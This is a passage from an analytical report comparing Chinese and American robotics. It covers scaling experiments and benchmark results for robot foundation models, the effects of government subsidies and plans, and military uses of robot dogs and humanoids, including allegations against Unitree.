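In one of the clearest experiments, Xiaomi's researchers pretrained copies of the same model on different amounts of handheld-gripper data, then gave every copy the same further training on robots. The robots had to store shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa, in rooms and with objects that were new to them.

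| Hours of pretraining data | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| about 2,500 | 53% |
| about 10,000 | 69% |
| about 20,000 | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, and the last 10,000 by only 6. A larger model helped too. With 20,000 hours of data, a version with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 79% for one with about 10 billion.

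Wu and colleagues at the Chinese robotics company Robbyant found a similar pattern with teleoperated data. They increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested the results on 25 physical tasks. Success kept rising, with no sign of levelling off.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) measured the effect of first-person human video on simulated tasks. Success was 69.5% with no video, 71.2% with 100 hours and 80.0% with 10,000 hours. It rose roughly logarithmically, by about 4.4 points for each tenfold increase in hours. If that trend continued, reaching 95% would take about 25 million hours. But a version of the model with a different internal design and a different way of representing movement reached 87.9% without human video, so better engineering helped more on these familiar tasks than 10,000 hours of video did. The video helped more in unfamiliar conditions, which matter more for a general-purpose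 robot.

*UniWAM* (2026) found that adding an equal amount of human video to robot training data made results worse when the amount of data was small and began to help only at about 1,000 hours. It tested 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data. *HumanScale* (2026), however, reports that human video can work better than robot data for pretraining, and attributes the steady gains from 100 to 5,000 hours to the variety of activities in the video.

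An earlier study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), found that adding new places and objects helps more than adding demonstrations with the same ones. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that robot models are usually more sensitive to the camera's angle and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting, so training centres would probably gain more from moving their cameras than from changing the lighting.

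Even the best of these results are far from what a business needs. Some training centres report 95% success on certain tasks, but at that success rate a robot handling 1,000 parcels a day would make 50 mistakes daily. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that expecting such data to produce robots that can work anywhere is not crazy, "just very unproven".

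### Chinese and American models on the same tasks

The largest published comparison on physical robots is Robbyant's own. Its researchers fine-tuned each model on 130 demonstrations per task, then ran 15 trials of each of 100 tabletop tasks on several types of robot. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished every step within three minutes. A separate progress score gave partial credit for completed steps.

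| Model | Developer | Success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | Robbyant, China | 16.9% | 35.2% |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence, United States | 13.0% | 27.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Nvidia, United States | 7.3% | 16.7% |
| WALL-OSS | X Square Robot, China | 3.9% | 10.7% |

Chinese models came first and last, and even the winner failed five times out of six. Robbyant had an interest in the result, and some of its researchers helped design the tasks. But they used the same robots and training data for every model and published the results of individual tasks, including many that π0.5 won.

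China's lead is larger in Xiaomi's comparison. After fine-tuning on the four new jobs, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of trials and π0.5 in 40%. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's model scored 57%, GR00T N1.6 22% and π0.5 17%. But Xiaomi published its model in July 2026, and both American models date from 2025.

Independent tests don't yet settle the question. *RoboChallenge* (2025) introduced a service that runs other developers' models on its own robots, which removes one source of bias. Its first round covered two models from Physical Intelligence, one from Microsoft and one based on OpenVLA, so it could not compare American companies with Chinese ones. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) applies one set of rules to six open models, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5, Nvidia's newer GR00T N1.7, and models from Unitree and Xiaomi. It ran the Physical Intelligence and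 Nvidia models exactly as the rules required but could only approximately reproduce Unitree's, so the comparison with Unitree is less even.

Among models that anyone can download, the best Chinese ones now appear to match or beat the American ones in tests. These tests leave out models that companies keep private, such as Figure's Helix. American companies probably still have the best systems overall, but this judgement rests mainly on the opinions of people in the industry. MERICS found in April 2026 that Chinese developers still looked to American research for breakthroughs and lacked general-purpose models of their own. Three months later, *China's robot firms' lament* (Wency Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese robot companies were still complaining that they lacked both data and a good "brain".

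### Do working robots supply the data?

Few humanoids do work that would produce useful data. More than 85% of those shipped in 2025 went to performances, education, research and exhibitions, according to IDC figures in *Embodied intelligence enters real-world tests* (Li, 2026). That leaves at most 2,700 of the 18,000 shipped for everything else. A dancing robot usually follows a fixed routine, and a university that buys a robot for experiments doesn't have to send the recordings back to its maker. Liu Yang, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Infiforce, said that many supposedly commercial orders in 2025 were "display purchases" for publicity, or partnerships to collect data.

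Little had changed by mid-2026. Zhu Kai, who manages the Shijingshan training centre, told The Standard that fewer than 5% of the 23,000 humanoids China shipped in the first half of the year could do practical work on a production line. Zhu blamed a shortage of good training data, an explanation that serves the centre's interests.

China's two million industrial robots add even less. Most are fixed machines that do one job. A welding arm that repeats a 30-second movement for 16 hours makes it 1,920 times a day, and the second day's data are almost identical to the first's. Many of these arms also have no camera, so they can't record how to change a movement when the scene changes, which is what a vision-language-action model most needs to learn. The Wire China article is therefore wrong to treat every installed robot as a source of training data.

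Sales growth has also owed little to better models. Humanoid shipments rose about sixfold in 2025, mostly for uses that require little intelligence. Factories will be harder to sell to while humanoids work at half the speed of a person, as UBTech's founder says they do. Liu said that industrial customers want a robot that cuts their costs and runs for three to six months without stopping, and that no company had fully met those requirements.

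More data may not be enough to make robots ready for factories. Gao Yang, a co-founder of Spirit AI, told Reuters that "the brain is indeed the weakest link," but Cang Yu of Galbot says in Gasgoo's *Galbot's Cang Yu* (2026) that the brain is ready and the hands are holding robots back. If Cang is right, factories will have to wait for better hands no matter how good the models become.

Supporters of the loop can point to a few early cases where it seems to work. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Robotera, told Yicai Global that the company's parcel-handling robots were inaccurate on their first day but improved considerably with data from the job. Xi recommends sending robots out at about 70 points out of 100 and letting them learn the rest at work. The first robots took months to improve, and Xi thinks later ones could take weeks. These claims come from a seller and aren't backed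 by published success rates. Still, parcel sorting is a good place to try the idea because the objects vary and mistakes usually do little harm.

X Square Robot has found households willing to pay for a robot that is still learning. A customer in Beijing paid 149 yuan for a three-hour visit. The robot took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing, and a human housekeeper who came with it did most of the chores. The price probably covers little more than the cost of the housekeeper, but the company gets recordings from a real home.

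State-owned companies could put far more robots to work before the robots are good enough to sell on merit. In June 2026, China's industry ministry and the agency that supervises central state-owned companies launched a plan to find more than 100 valuable uses for humanoids by the end of the year and to build the capacity to deploy tens of thousands. Provinces and state-owned companies have to provide real workplaces and measure whether the robots improve productivity, safety and reliability. Once a robot works at one site, similar sites are supposed to adopt it.

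Cheung's best argument is that even imperfect robots would then produce data, experience and customers. A state-owned early buyer can give robot makers the kind of workplace access that private factory owners might refuse. Some factory owners in Guangdong are reluctant even to let their workers wear cameras, because they worry it will slow the workers down. But a state-owned company may also buy robots because the government wants it to, and keep them even when they aren't worth the money. Repeat orders from private factories would be much better evidence that the data had made the robots useful.

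## What have governments done for robotics, and how much did it matter?

Since 2015 the Chinese government has treated robots as a national priority and has helped companies make and buy them. The United States has funded a lot of robotics research, much of it military, but still appears to have no national strategy. China's plans probably contributed less to its lead than their timing suggests. Studies that compare subsidised Chinese companies with others find little gain in productivity, and China's robot makers have benefited greatly from suppliers that developed to serve the car, phone and drone industries.

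### China's plans from 2015 to 2030

China's central government sets its priorities in Five-Year Plans. Ministries, state banks and local officials use these to decide what to favour, then write narrower plans of their own. A Five-Year Plan seldom includes a budget for a particular industry, so they also have to look for the money. Local officials who want promotion have good reason to join in, so one line in a national plan can lead to dozens of local programmes.

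China made robotics a priority in 2015 with Made in China 2025, a programme to move the country from low-cost assembly to advanced manufacturing. Robotics was one of the programme's ten priority industries, and a development plan for robots followed in 2016, according to CSIS's *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*. Foreign governments objected to the programme's subsidies, and Beijing eventually stopped using the name. According to Robohub, it continued to pursue the same aims through plans for individual industries.

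The industry ministry's 2021 robotics plan offered support for research and development so that Chinese companies could replace foreign suppliers of critical components. The government then tried to increase demand with its 2023 "Robot+" plan, choosing ten areas, including farming, logistics and health care, where it wanted more Chinese robots at work. Private factory owners could still decide not to buy, although Robohub describes the plan as a mandate.

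The 2023 plan also set a target of doubling robot density between 2020 and 2025. China had about 943,000 factory robots in 2020 and at least 2.2 million at the end of 2025, so it passed the target unless its manufacturing workforce grew by more than a sixth. IFR's correction of the Chinese density figure doesn't affect this result if both years use the same definition of the workforce. MERICS reports that the government now wants to double density by 2030.

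Embodied AI came later, first appearing in the Chinese government's annual work report in 2025. The 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan treats it as a new source of growth, and the IFR interprets the plan as a shift in Chinese AI research towards physical uses. The plan also introduced ways for the state to share investors' risk, according to *Robots Made in America* (2026), a US House Science Committee briefing for a congressional hearing.

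### How support reaches a robot company

A young robot company gets much of its help from a city or district, because local governments compete to attract promising firms. A district that owns a half-empty industrial park may begin by renting a start-up a floor cheaply, which costs the district less than a cash grant of the same value. Shenzhen and Dongguan have gone further and put research institutes, component suppliers and test sites in the same clusters.

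China's research grants for robotics are smaller than the publicity might suggest. An IFR review of public research programmes put the 2024 round of the country's main national programme for intelligent robots at $45.2 million. State investment funds provide more money, which they use to buy shares in companies. Unlike a grant-making agency, a fund then becomes a part-owner and may press for sales or a stock market listing.

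Purchase subsidies go to the customer. Guangzhou has paid 20% of the price of locally made robots since 2014, and some provinces and cities cover up to 30% of the cost of an automation project. For example, a welding robot that costs 200,000 yuan installed and saves 80,000 yuan a year pays for itself in two and a half years, which is too slow for an owner who wants the money back in two. A 20% subsidy cuts the price to 160,000 yuan and the payback period to two years.

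But the subsidy also goes to owners who would have bought the robot anyway. If 80 of every 100 buyers would have bought one without it, the city pays out 4 million yuan and gets 20 extra robots. Each extra robot then costs the city 200,000 yuan, which is the robot's full price.

Even a generous subsidy is too small to make a humanoid worth buying for a factory that cares only about cost. With a 30% subsidy, a 300,000-yuan industrial model, among the cheapest, would still cost the buyer 210,000 yuan, well above the 160,000 at which Guotai Securities considers the purchase worthwhile. Companies that buy humanoids with this subsidy must therefore have other reasons, such as publicity, experiments or pleasing the local government.

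The Chinese state also buys robots. In 2025 the state-owned phone company China Mobile, which held a stake in Unitree, awarded a humanoid contract worth about $17 million to Unitree and AgiBot, according to *Testimony of Michael Robbins* (2026). Robbins heads the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, which represents American drone and robot makers. The whole contract, including AgiBot's share, equalled about 8% of Unitree's revenue from robots that year. Public universities are probably more important state customers for Unitree, because they buy so many of its machines.

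Standards cost the government very little. China's industry ministry has set up a committee to write standards for humanoids. A standard wrist connector, for example, would let a robot maker change its supplier of hands without redesigning the arm. But a standard can also lock in a design before anyone knows which one works best, and companies on the committee have an incentive to favor rules that suit their own machines.

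### Announced money and spent money

Chinese governments have announced enormous sums. The provincial and city figures below come from CSIS, and the national ones from MERICS and Robbins.

| Announcement | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National and regional venture funds | 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) over 20 years | Robotics and other new technologies |
| Guangdong province | about $130 billion | Replacing workers with machines |
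| Anhui province | about $83 billion | Upgrading factories |
| National support, late 2024 and early 2025 | over $20 billion | Grants, loans, tax credits and state venture capital for robotics |
| City of Beijing, 2023 | $1.4 billion | A robotics fund |

None of these figures shows what governments spent on robots. Guangdong's pledge is far too large to be for robots alone. An American manufacturer may pay $50,000 or more to buy and install a robot, according to the House Science Committee. At $50,000 each, the 354,000 industrial robots that China installed in 2025 would have cost about $18 billion, so the pledge could have paid for seven years of installations at that rate. The pledge must include a lot of other machinery, and probably money that companies were going to spend themselves.

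When officials announced the national fund in March 2025, they said they hoped to attract nearly a trillion yuan from local governments and private investors. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 50 billion yuan a year, which robotics has to share with other technologies. Robbins describes the money as support for AI and robotics start-ups, but the House committee's briefing lists quantum computing and clean energy among the technologies in China's 2025 investment plans.

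The $20 billion is closer to real support, because Robbins describes it as money the government had already allocated. But it still combines kinds of support that are worth very different amounts to a company. If a state bank lends a robot maker $100 million at 3% interest when a private bank would charge 5%, the company saves $2 million a year. Counting the whole loan makes the support look 50 times larger.

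### What the United States has funded

The National Robotics Initiative (NRI) was the closest thing to a national civilian programme. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities, ran it with other federal agencies to develop robots that work with people. The agencies invested over $250 million in more than 300 projects in 12 years, according to NSF's *NRI Sunset Announcement*. That averages about $21 million a year and roughly $800,000 per project, enough for a professor and a few students but not for a factory.

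NSF closed the initiative in 2022 and planned a webinar that June to answer researchers' questions and present its other robotics grants (*Informational Webinar*, 2022). Researchers can still apply to NSF's Foundational Research in Robotics programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology studies grasping and mobile robots, NASA has built humanoids, and the Department of Energy is supporting 14 projects in robotics, automated laboratories and the control of large experiments. The health research agency ARPA-H is funding robots meant to perform surgery without direct human control.

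American university groups can therefore still get federal money, but from agencies with separate goals. Funding from NSF, their largest civilian source, has also become less predictable. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting NSF's total budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided about $8.75 billion. A professor deciding whether to take on a doctoral student for five years has to consider the proposal as well as the final budget.

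Military budgets are much larger. Robohub reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 and $53.6 billion for autonomous systems and drones in 2027. The 2026 request was more than 600 times what the National Robotics Initiative spent in an average year. But these figures are requests, not approved budgets, and much of the money is for drones and other weapons rather than research. Robohub also notes that the Pentagon does not help companies produce robots at scale for civilian buyers.

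One exception is the Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing (ARM) Institute, which the defence department has funded since 2017. It has more than 450 members from companies, universities and government. At its hub in Pittsburgh, a manufacturer can test whether a robot suits a job before buying one. CSIS's comparison of the institute's $30 million budget with China's trillion-yuan venture fund is a poor one, because the Chinese figure is the investment hoped for over 20 years across many technologies.

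### Attempts at an American strategy

The US government has shown more interest in robotics since 2025. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged federal investment in robotics and called for a meeting on supply chains, which took place in March 2026 with about 100 participants. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also met robotics executives to discuss a national strategy, according to *Trump administration eyes national robotics strategy in effort to compete with China* (Culverhouse, 2025).

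In April 2026, the administration was considering an executive order that could appoint a central coordinator for robotics. Burnstein (2026) told Congress in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology* that no federal office regularly dealt with the industry. In August, according to Zhang, Burnstein told reporters in Beijing that the United States had never had a national robotics strategy. The National Robotics Initiative paid for research but had no plan for factories, suppliers or customers, so it was not such a strategy.

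Members of Congress from both parties have proposed a temporary commission of 18 experts to study the United States' position in robotics and recommend policies (Office of Congresswoman Jennifer McClellan, 2026). The House bill appeared in February, and four senators introduced the Senate version, the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in June. The House bill was still before a committee in late July.

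On 28 October 2026 President Trump signed a proclamation declaring imported robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security. It imposed no tariffs but ordered trade talks, with a report due by late April 2027. If the talks fail, the president's options include a programme to encourage investment in American production, according to Stan (2026), in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*. The programme would be the first large federal effort to support robot manufacturing, but in early December it was still only an option.

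### Europe, Japan and South Korea

The European Union has mostly supported joint research by companies and universities. Its SPARC partnership, which ran from 2014 to 2020, was to combine up to €700 million of EU money with an expected €2.1 billion from industry. Its successor covers AI and data as well as robots, with up to €1.3 billion each from the EU and industry by 2030. These totals, like the Chinese ones, include private money that companies had promised but not yet spent.

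Germany's best-known industrial programme, Industrie 4.0, aims to connect factories digitally, and robots are only one part of it. The federal government launched the Robotics Institute Germany in 2024 to support research, with about €20 million over four years. The institute links existing university groups instead of building a new laboratory, so they can share equipment and teaching cheaply, but it can't pay for many new robots.

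German workers had more protection from automation than workers in many countries. CSIS reports that those exposed to robots often moved to new jobs in the same company, with help from retraining programmes and long-term employment incentives, although wages stagnated for some. Such policies can help robot makers indirectly by making workers less likely to resist robots. Burnstein recalls that early robot companies in the United States faced worker protests, and fear of job losses probably kept the government from helping them.

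Japan is the clearest precedent for China's approach. An American company, Unimation, made the first industrial robots, and more than 100 other American robot companies followed. Japan's trade ministry then supported robot makers, researchers and users, and by the early 1980s Japan had overtaken the United States in making and using robots. Government support included a leasing company, set up in 1980 with cheap loans from a state bank, which let small firms rent robots they couldn't afford to buy.

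South Korea has had a robot law since 2008 and has regularly renewed its national plan. The latest plan calls for more than 3 trillion won of public and private investment by 2030 and a million robots in use. It is hard to tell how much such plans contributed to Korea's high robot density, though supporters of national strategies often credit them for it. Japan and Korea had large car and electronics companies that needed robots, and Germany reached a high density with the same kind of industry and a much looser strategy.

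### Did the plans create China's lead?

Robbins says state backing is the reason Chinese companies shipped about 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025, and describes the same sequence in solar panels, electric cars and drones. The government subsidises makers and buyers, companies grow at home, and then they export at prices foreign rivals can't match. Robbins speaks for some of those rivals, and the examples are all Chinese successes. A fair test would also have to include passenger aircraft and advanced chips, which Made in China 2025 covered too and where Chinese companies still trail the leaders after years of heavy support.

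It's also unclear how much the government's plans contributed to the rise of Chinese industrial robots. Chinese brands' share of their home market grew from 30% to 57% in about a decade. Robohub credits the plans, but the share might have grown anyway as young companies gained experience and electronics factories demanded cheaper robot arms.

Components offer a better comparison, because the 2021 plan aimed to replace foreign suppliers of several kinds of parts. China is strong in motors and batteries, which other industries buy in huge numbers, and weak in precise ball screws, which they buy much less. If the robotics plan were the main cause of these results, they should depend less on what other industries buy. This evidence is only suggestive, because grinding precise screws is also harder than assembling batteries.

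Robbins cites the fall in Unitree's average humanoid price, from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, as a sign of subsidised production. But Unitree's humanoid revenue in 2023 was only about 3 million yuan, so the 2023 average covers roughly five robots, all much larger than the G1 it sells today. Cheap loans or subsidies to suppliers may have helped the company, but its gross margins are too high for it to be selling below production cost.

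CSIS instead compares the number of robots in each country with the number expected from its wages, since high wages make robots more attractive. By that measure China has over twelve times as many as expected, and the United States only two thirds. CSIS attributes the difference to Chinese strategy. The Chinese figure is probably far too high, because estimates of this kind used IFR's old density numbers. With the corrected numbers, China has about four times as many as expected. Some of that excess must reflect China's large electronics industry, which uses many robots at any wage.

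Private founders also entered the field before the national plan for embodied AI. Unitree, which began with private money, was already selling humanoids when embodied AI entered the government's work report in 2025. Even UBTech, which CSIS presents as a product of the Chinese system, had early contracts with Apple and Disney, which had no reason to follow a Chinese Five-Year Plan.

However, the supply chains that helped these founders were partly a result of government policy outside the robotics plans. Scott Kennedy estimated in *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) that the Chinese government supported electric cars with about $230 billion between 2009 and 2023. Some of that money paid to expand the battery and motor factories that robot makers now use.

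The distinction still matters a great deal to Western governments. If a robotics plan produced China's lead, another country could try to copy the plan. If the lead came mostly from two decades of building cars, phones and drones, a robotics plan alone would give a company in Ohio or Bavaria some money and a strategy, but not a nearby motor factory.

Policy probably matters more for humanoids than for industrial arms. A factory owner buys an arm to save money and will usually stop buying if it doesn't. Most humanoids can't yet save their buyers money, so their makers rely on sales to universities, training centres, exhibitions and state-owned companies. Public money supports many of these customers. Without it, China would probably still make most of the world's humanoids, because its parts are cheap and its companies work quickly, but it would make fewer.

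### Studies of Chinese subsidies

Economists have tested Chinese industrial policy by comparing companies that received support with similar ones that didn't. Suppose the supported companies go from 10 patents a year to 16, while the others go from 10 to 15. The supported companies would probably have gained five patents a year anyway, so economists attribute only one of the six to the policy. The comparison works only if the two groups would have developed in the same way without the support.

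Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li studied companies listed on the Chinese stock market in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022). Companies that the Made in China 2025 programme targeted seem to have received more subsidies for innovation. But the researchers found little statistical evidence that these companies became more productive or profitable, spent more on research or obtained more patents.

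*Picking Winners?* (2022), which they wrote with Mengjia Ren, looks at subsidies more broadly, covering listed companies from 2007 to 2018. If anything, direct subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, and the companies that received them had slower productivity growth afterwards. The subsidies were, however, associated with higher employment in the same year. This fits the familiar problem that a mayor may prefer to help a struggling factory with 5,000 workers over a promising laboratory with 20.

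Both studies cast doubt on CSIS's description of the Chinese system as a filter that finds winners and then backs them. They don't refute it for robots, because few robotics start-ups were on the stock market before 2018 and the data end before the humanoid boom. The method can also miss benefits that spread to other companies. If a subsidised motor maker cuts its prices, every robot company gains, including those in the comparison group, so the measured effect of the subsidy shrinks.

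*China's Industrial Policy* (2019), by Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur, examined a whole industry instead. In the 2000s China set out to become the world's largest shipbuilder. The researchers used data on shipyards around the world to model how companies decide to enter the business, expand, build ships or close. They then ran the model without the subsidies and found that the policy had greatly increased Chinese investment, the number of shipyards and the country's share of the world market. It had also left the industry with many small producers and idle yards.

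In that study, subsidies for production and investment could be justified if the government's goal was market share, but subsidies that attracted new companies were wasteful. Distortions would also have been much smaller if the government had focused on the more productive shipyards. These results depend on the model, since nobody can observe Chinese shipbuilding without the policy, and ships are a much older product than humanoids. But Chinese local governments are again spending to attract new companies to a crowded industry.

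The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because a subsidy can help a country produce more and take sales from foreign rivals without making its companies any better at their work. China's lead is largest in things that subsidies seem able to increase, such as the number of machines and market share. There is much less reason to think that subsidies have produced China's best robotics research, or that more subsidies would give robots better judgement.

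### Too many humanoid makers

The shipbuilding study's warning about new entrants already applies to humanoid robots. According to MERICS, many of China's roughly 150 humanoid makers are fighting a price war and spending heavily on research before their robots are ready to sell widely. A representative of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, has warned publicly that the crowded market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research.

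Duplication can be useful when nobody knows whether a robot hand should have three fingers or five, because several companies can try different designs. The benefit disappears when 50 companies build nearly the same robot with parts from the same suppliers. Each pays its own engineers to solve the same balance problem, and none sells enough machines to spread the cost.

Local subsidies can encourage companies to split production among several cities. Guangzhou's discount applies to robots made locally, so a company from another city has a reason to open a plant there. If four cities have similar rules, a company that makes 1,000 robots a year may do better with four plants making 250 each, because it collects four sets of subsidies, even though one larger plant could make the robots at a lower cost.

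Rules that favour humanoids can also distort designs. A wheeled base with one arm may be the best machine for moving boxes, but if a city discounts only humanoids, its maker has a reason to add a head and a second arm. The industry has no agreed definition of a humanoid, so officials could disagree about which robots qualify. This incentive doesn't prove that subsidies have shaped any particular Chinese robot.

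MERICS thinks the new standards committee may speed up closures, because small makers could struggle to meet common requirements. Closures would hurt the local governments and investors that backed the failed companies. A laboratory that bought a cheap robot from one of these companies might also find that nobody can repair it or update its software.

China had a similar scare in 2016, when Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, warned that too many companies were making low-end industrial robots. Many of them stayed small, but Chinese brands together later won more than half of the home market. An official warning of overcapacity is therefore a good reason to doubt the future of the average humanoid company, but much less reason to doubt the strongest ones.

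## Does strength in civilian robotics carry over into military power?

Chinese factories could probably supply an army with legged robots much faster than American factories. The military value of these robots is less clear. Soldiers have taken armed robot dogs on exercises and on at least one real operation, but nobody has published good evidence that legged robots changed the outcome of a fight.

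Civilian robotics can contribute to military power in three ways. Armies can buy civilian robots and adapt them, factories can switch from making civilian machines to making military machines or parts, and engineers can apply ideas from civilian work to military work. When small civilian drones became weapons in Ukraine, the supply of parts mattered more than the adaptation of finished drones. Adapted robots get most of the attention because they look alarming on film.

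### Armed robots on film

In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog armed with an automatic rifle during a joint exercise with Cambodia. *Machine-gun-armed robot dogs appear in El Salvador's Haiti offensive* (Matthews, 2026) reports that it moved alongside soldiers and fired at a target. The exercise did not test the robot under enemy fire.

On 12 November 2026, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador published a video from a real operation in Haiti, showing robot dogs with guns on their backs accompanying Salvadoran soldiers against gangs in Port-au-Prince. The video doesn't show the robots firing, and nobody has independently confirmed whether they took part in the fighting. Federalna's *Robotski pas učestvovao u operaciji salvadorskih snaga na Haitiju* (2026) reports that Bukele posted another video on 29 November. A photo caption in *China tech war expands to humanoid robots*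 describes a robot dog shooting into a dark doorway, probably in that second video. El Salvador had introduced the machines in September as drug detectors. When the first video appeared, it had not explained how soldiers control them or named their maker, so the case can't be credited to Chinese or American industry.

Norinco's humanoids are the newest Chinese example. In August 2026 the company announced Fuxi, a full-size humanoid for patrols, reconnaissance and work in dangerous areas (People's Daily Online, *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot*, 2026). An operator's movements control the robot in real time. On 3 December state television's military channel showed a Norinco humanoid crawling, placing a dummy demolition charge and leading three four-legged "robot wolves" (Noude, *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots*, 2026). The humanoid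 is due to appear at the Zhuhai air show from 7 December.

The robot wolves scout, fire weapons and support troops, while the humanoid handles doors, stairs, vehicle hatches and control panels, according to People's Daily Online's Japanese edition. In one scene the humanoid crouches and waves the wolves forward. This gesture was presumably staged for the video, because the robots exchange data through fibre, 5G or paired radios, according to the Chinese site China.com.

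Nobody outside the programme knows how much these robots can do without an operator. If each humanoid copies one person's movements, a thousand humanoids need a thousand operators. They would keep soldiers out of danger but wouldn't give the army more soldiers. The number built is also unknown, and the Korean news site iNews24 reports that China has not revealed whether combat units have any.

### What the Chinese army is buying

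Younten (2026), in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, finds four-legged robots in all the major ground formations of China's Western Theatre Command, which faces India. This is a wider spread than the television pictures suggest. Much of the evidence comes from the army's own news sites and verified social media accounts. These are good sources for which units have robots, but the army has little reason to report breakdowns.

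Military humanoids are at an earlier stage. Humanoid Guide's *China accelerates research into military humanoid robots* summarises a review by Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other records. He found that military institutions were testing humanoids and trying to buy them. One tender, from May 2025, was for a humanoid with installation and training, and another that year was for a perception and hand-control system. Reuters could not establish whether anyone filled either order. In June 2026 the army budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label robot data. That is roughly the price of three of UBTech's full-size humanoids, and far less than an army would spend if it were about to equip whole units.

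Chinese start-ups are not the army's main suppliers of AI either. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from Georgetown's CSET, examined AI-related military contracts. Eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties, and Norinco was among the leading state-owned winners. Norinco says Fuxi uses only Chinese technology and came from its own innovation institute. An arms maker can still benefit from the civilian industry by buying its motors and batteries or hiring its engineers, which contract records would not show.

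### The allegations against Unitree

In May 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) published a bipartisan letter asking three American agencies to investigate Unitree. The committee identifies the rifle-carrying robot in the Cambodian exercise as a Unitree machine. It also accuses the company of taking state money, including emergency funding that saved it from collapse, and of selling to universities that do weapons research.

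The evidence for these claims is uneven. One source for the sales to North University of China is a procurement notice for an ordnance science project, which has an obvious military connection. The notice for Beihang University is for a force-feedback glove for its school of mechanical engineering, and such a glove could have many uses. The letter also describes a 2025 partnership between Unitree and Jianshe, one of the companies behind the army's robot wolf. It notes that the wolf's resemblance to Unitree's B2 has led to speculation about shared technology, but resemblance is poor evidence because most four-legged robots look alike.

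Kharon, a company that investigates corporate ties for clients worried about sanctions, later found in Chinese records that Unitree had sold technology to universities that supply equipment to army units. In a separate review, Kharon traced links from Unitree's partners to a weapons platform for front-line troops.

Unitree presents its robots as machines for logistics, rescue and household use, and has consistently opposed military applications, according to Kharon. In October 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other robotics organisations in an open letter against weaponising general-purpose robots. The signatories promised not to arm their robots or help others do so and, when possible, to check how customers planned to use them.

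The exercise in Cambodia doesn't prove that Unitree broke this promise, because an army can buy a cheap robot through a reseller and bolt on a rifle without asking the manufacturer. Sales to a university's ordnance programme are harder to reconcile with careful checks on customers. Public evidence shows that Chinese troops have used an armed Unitree robot and that the company has sold to institutions that serve the army, but it doesn't show that Unitree designed a weapon.

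The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives two grounds. The first is that Unitree is indirectly owned by, and affiliated with, the agency that supervises central state-owned companies. The connection may be China Mobile, which belongs to that agency and held a stake in Unitree. The second is that Unitree is a "Little Giant", a government title for promising specialised firms. The notice cites links to the Chinese armed forces for Norinco and for the games and messaging company Tencent, but not for Unitree, so the listing adds little to the evidence about weapons.

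The Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies has narrower effects than its name suggests. The Pentagon may not sign new contracts with listed companies, and a wider ban on buying their goods and services begins on 30 June 2027, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* explains that listing doesn't freeze a company's assets or automatically block exports. The Chinese government said it firmly opposed the additions to the list (ABC News' *China opposes US move to list top firms as military companies* (2026)).

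The US Army has also wanted Unitree's robots. Footnotes in the congressional letter cite two Army waivers, one in 2023 for two Go1 quadrupeds and one in 2024 for a Go2, both in a category for goods that American manufacturers can't supply. The most urgent concern in the letter was remote access to such machines. In March 2025 security researchers reported that the Go1 came with an undocumented connection to Unitree's servers, on by default, that let anyone with the right key watch its video. They found about 1,900 connected robots.

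### American military research and Unitree's robot dogs

Some of the engineering in Unitree's quadrupeds began with American military money. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that the US Army Research Laboratory and other military programmes paid for advances in four-legged movement, and that Unitree based its most successful designs on those advances. Its sources are a former defence technology official and three leading researchers from the project. The programme financed a group of universities, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology through its Biomimetic Robotics Lab.

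One of the researchers, Gavin Kenneally, said the Army project turned into "basically, the first Unitree robot that had any kind of scale". Kenneally has since run Ghost Robotics, a Unitree competitor, so he has an interest in the story, but his account fits the dates because the American electric quadrupeds came first. It also shows how hard it is for a country to keep the benefits of open university research. The United States paid for ideas that a Chinese company turned into a $1,600 robot dog.

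The Pentagon had supported legged robots long before that. Its research agency, DARPA, funded Boston Dynamics' BigDog in the 2000s and then a larger version that could carry about 180 kilograms for marines. The Marine Corps gave up on the larger robot in 2015, partly because its noisy engine would reveal marines' position. Boston Dynamics later sold a quieter electric quadruped, Spot, to civilian customers.

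American companies have armed robot dogs as well. In 2021 Ghost Robotics and the gun maker SWORD International showed a quadruped with a 6.5-millimetre rifle that an operator fires remotely. Ghost Robotics did not sign the 2022 pledge. In 2024 the Marine Corps' special operations command was reportedly testing similar machines.

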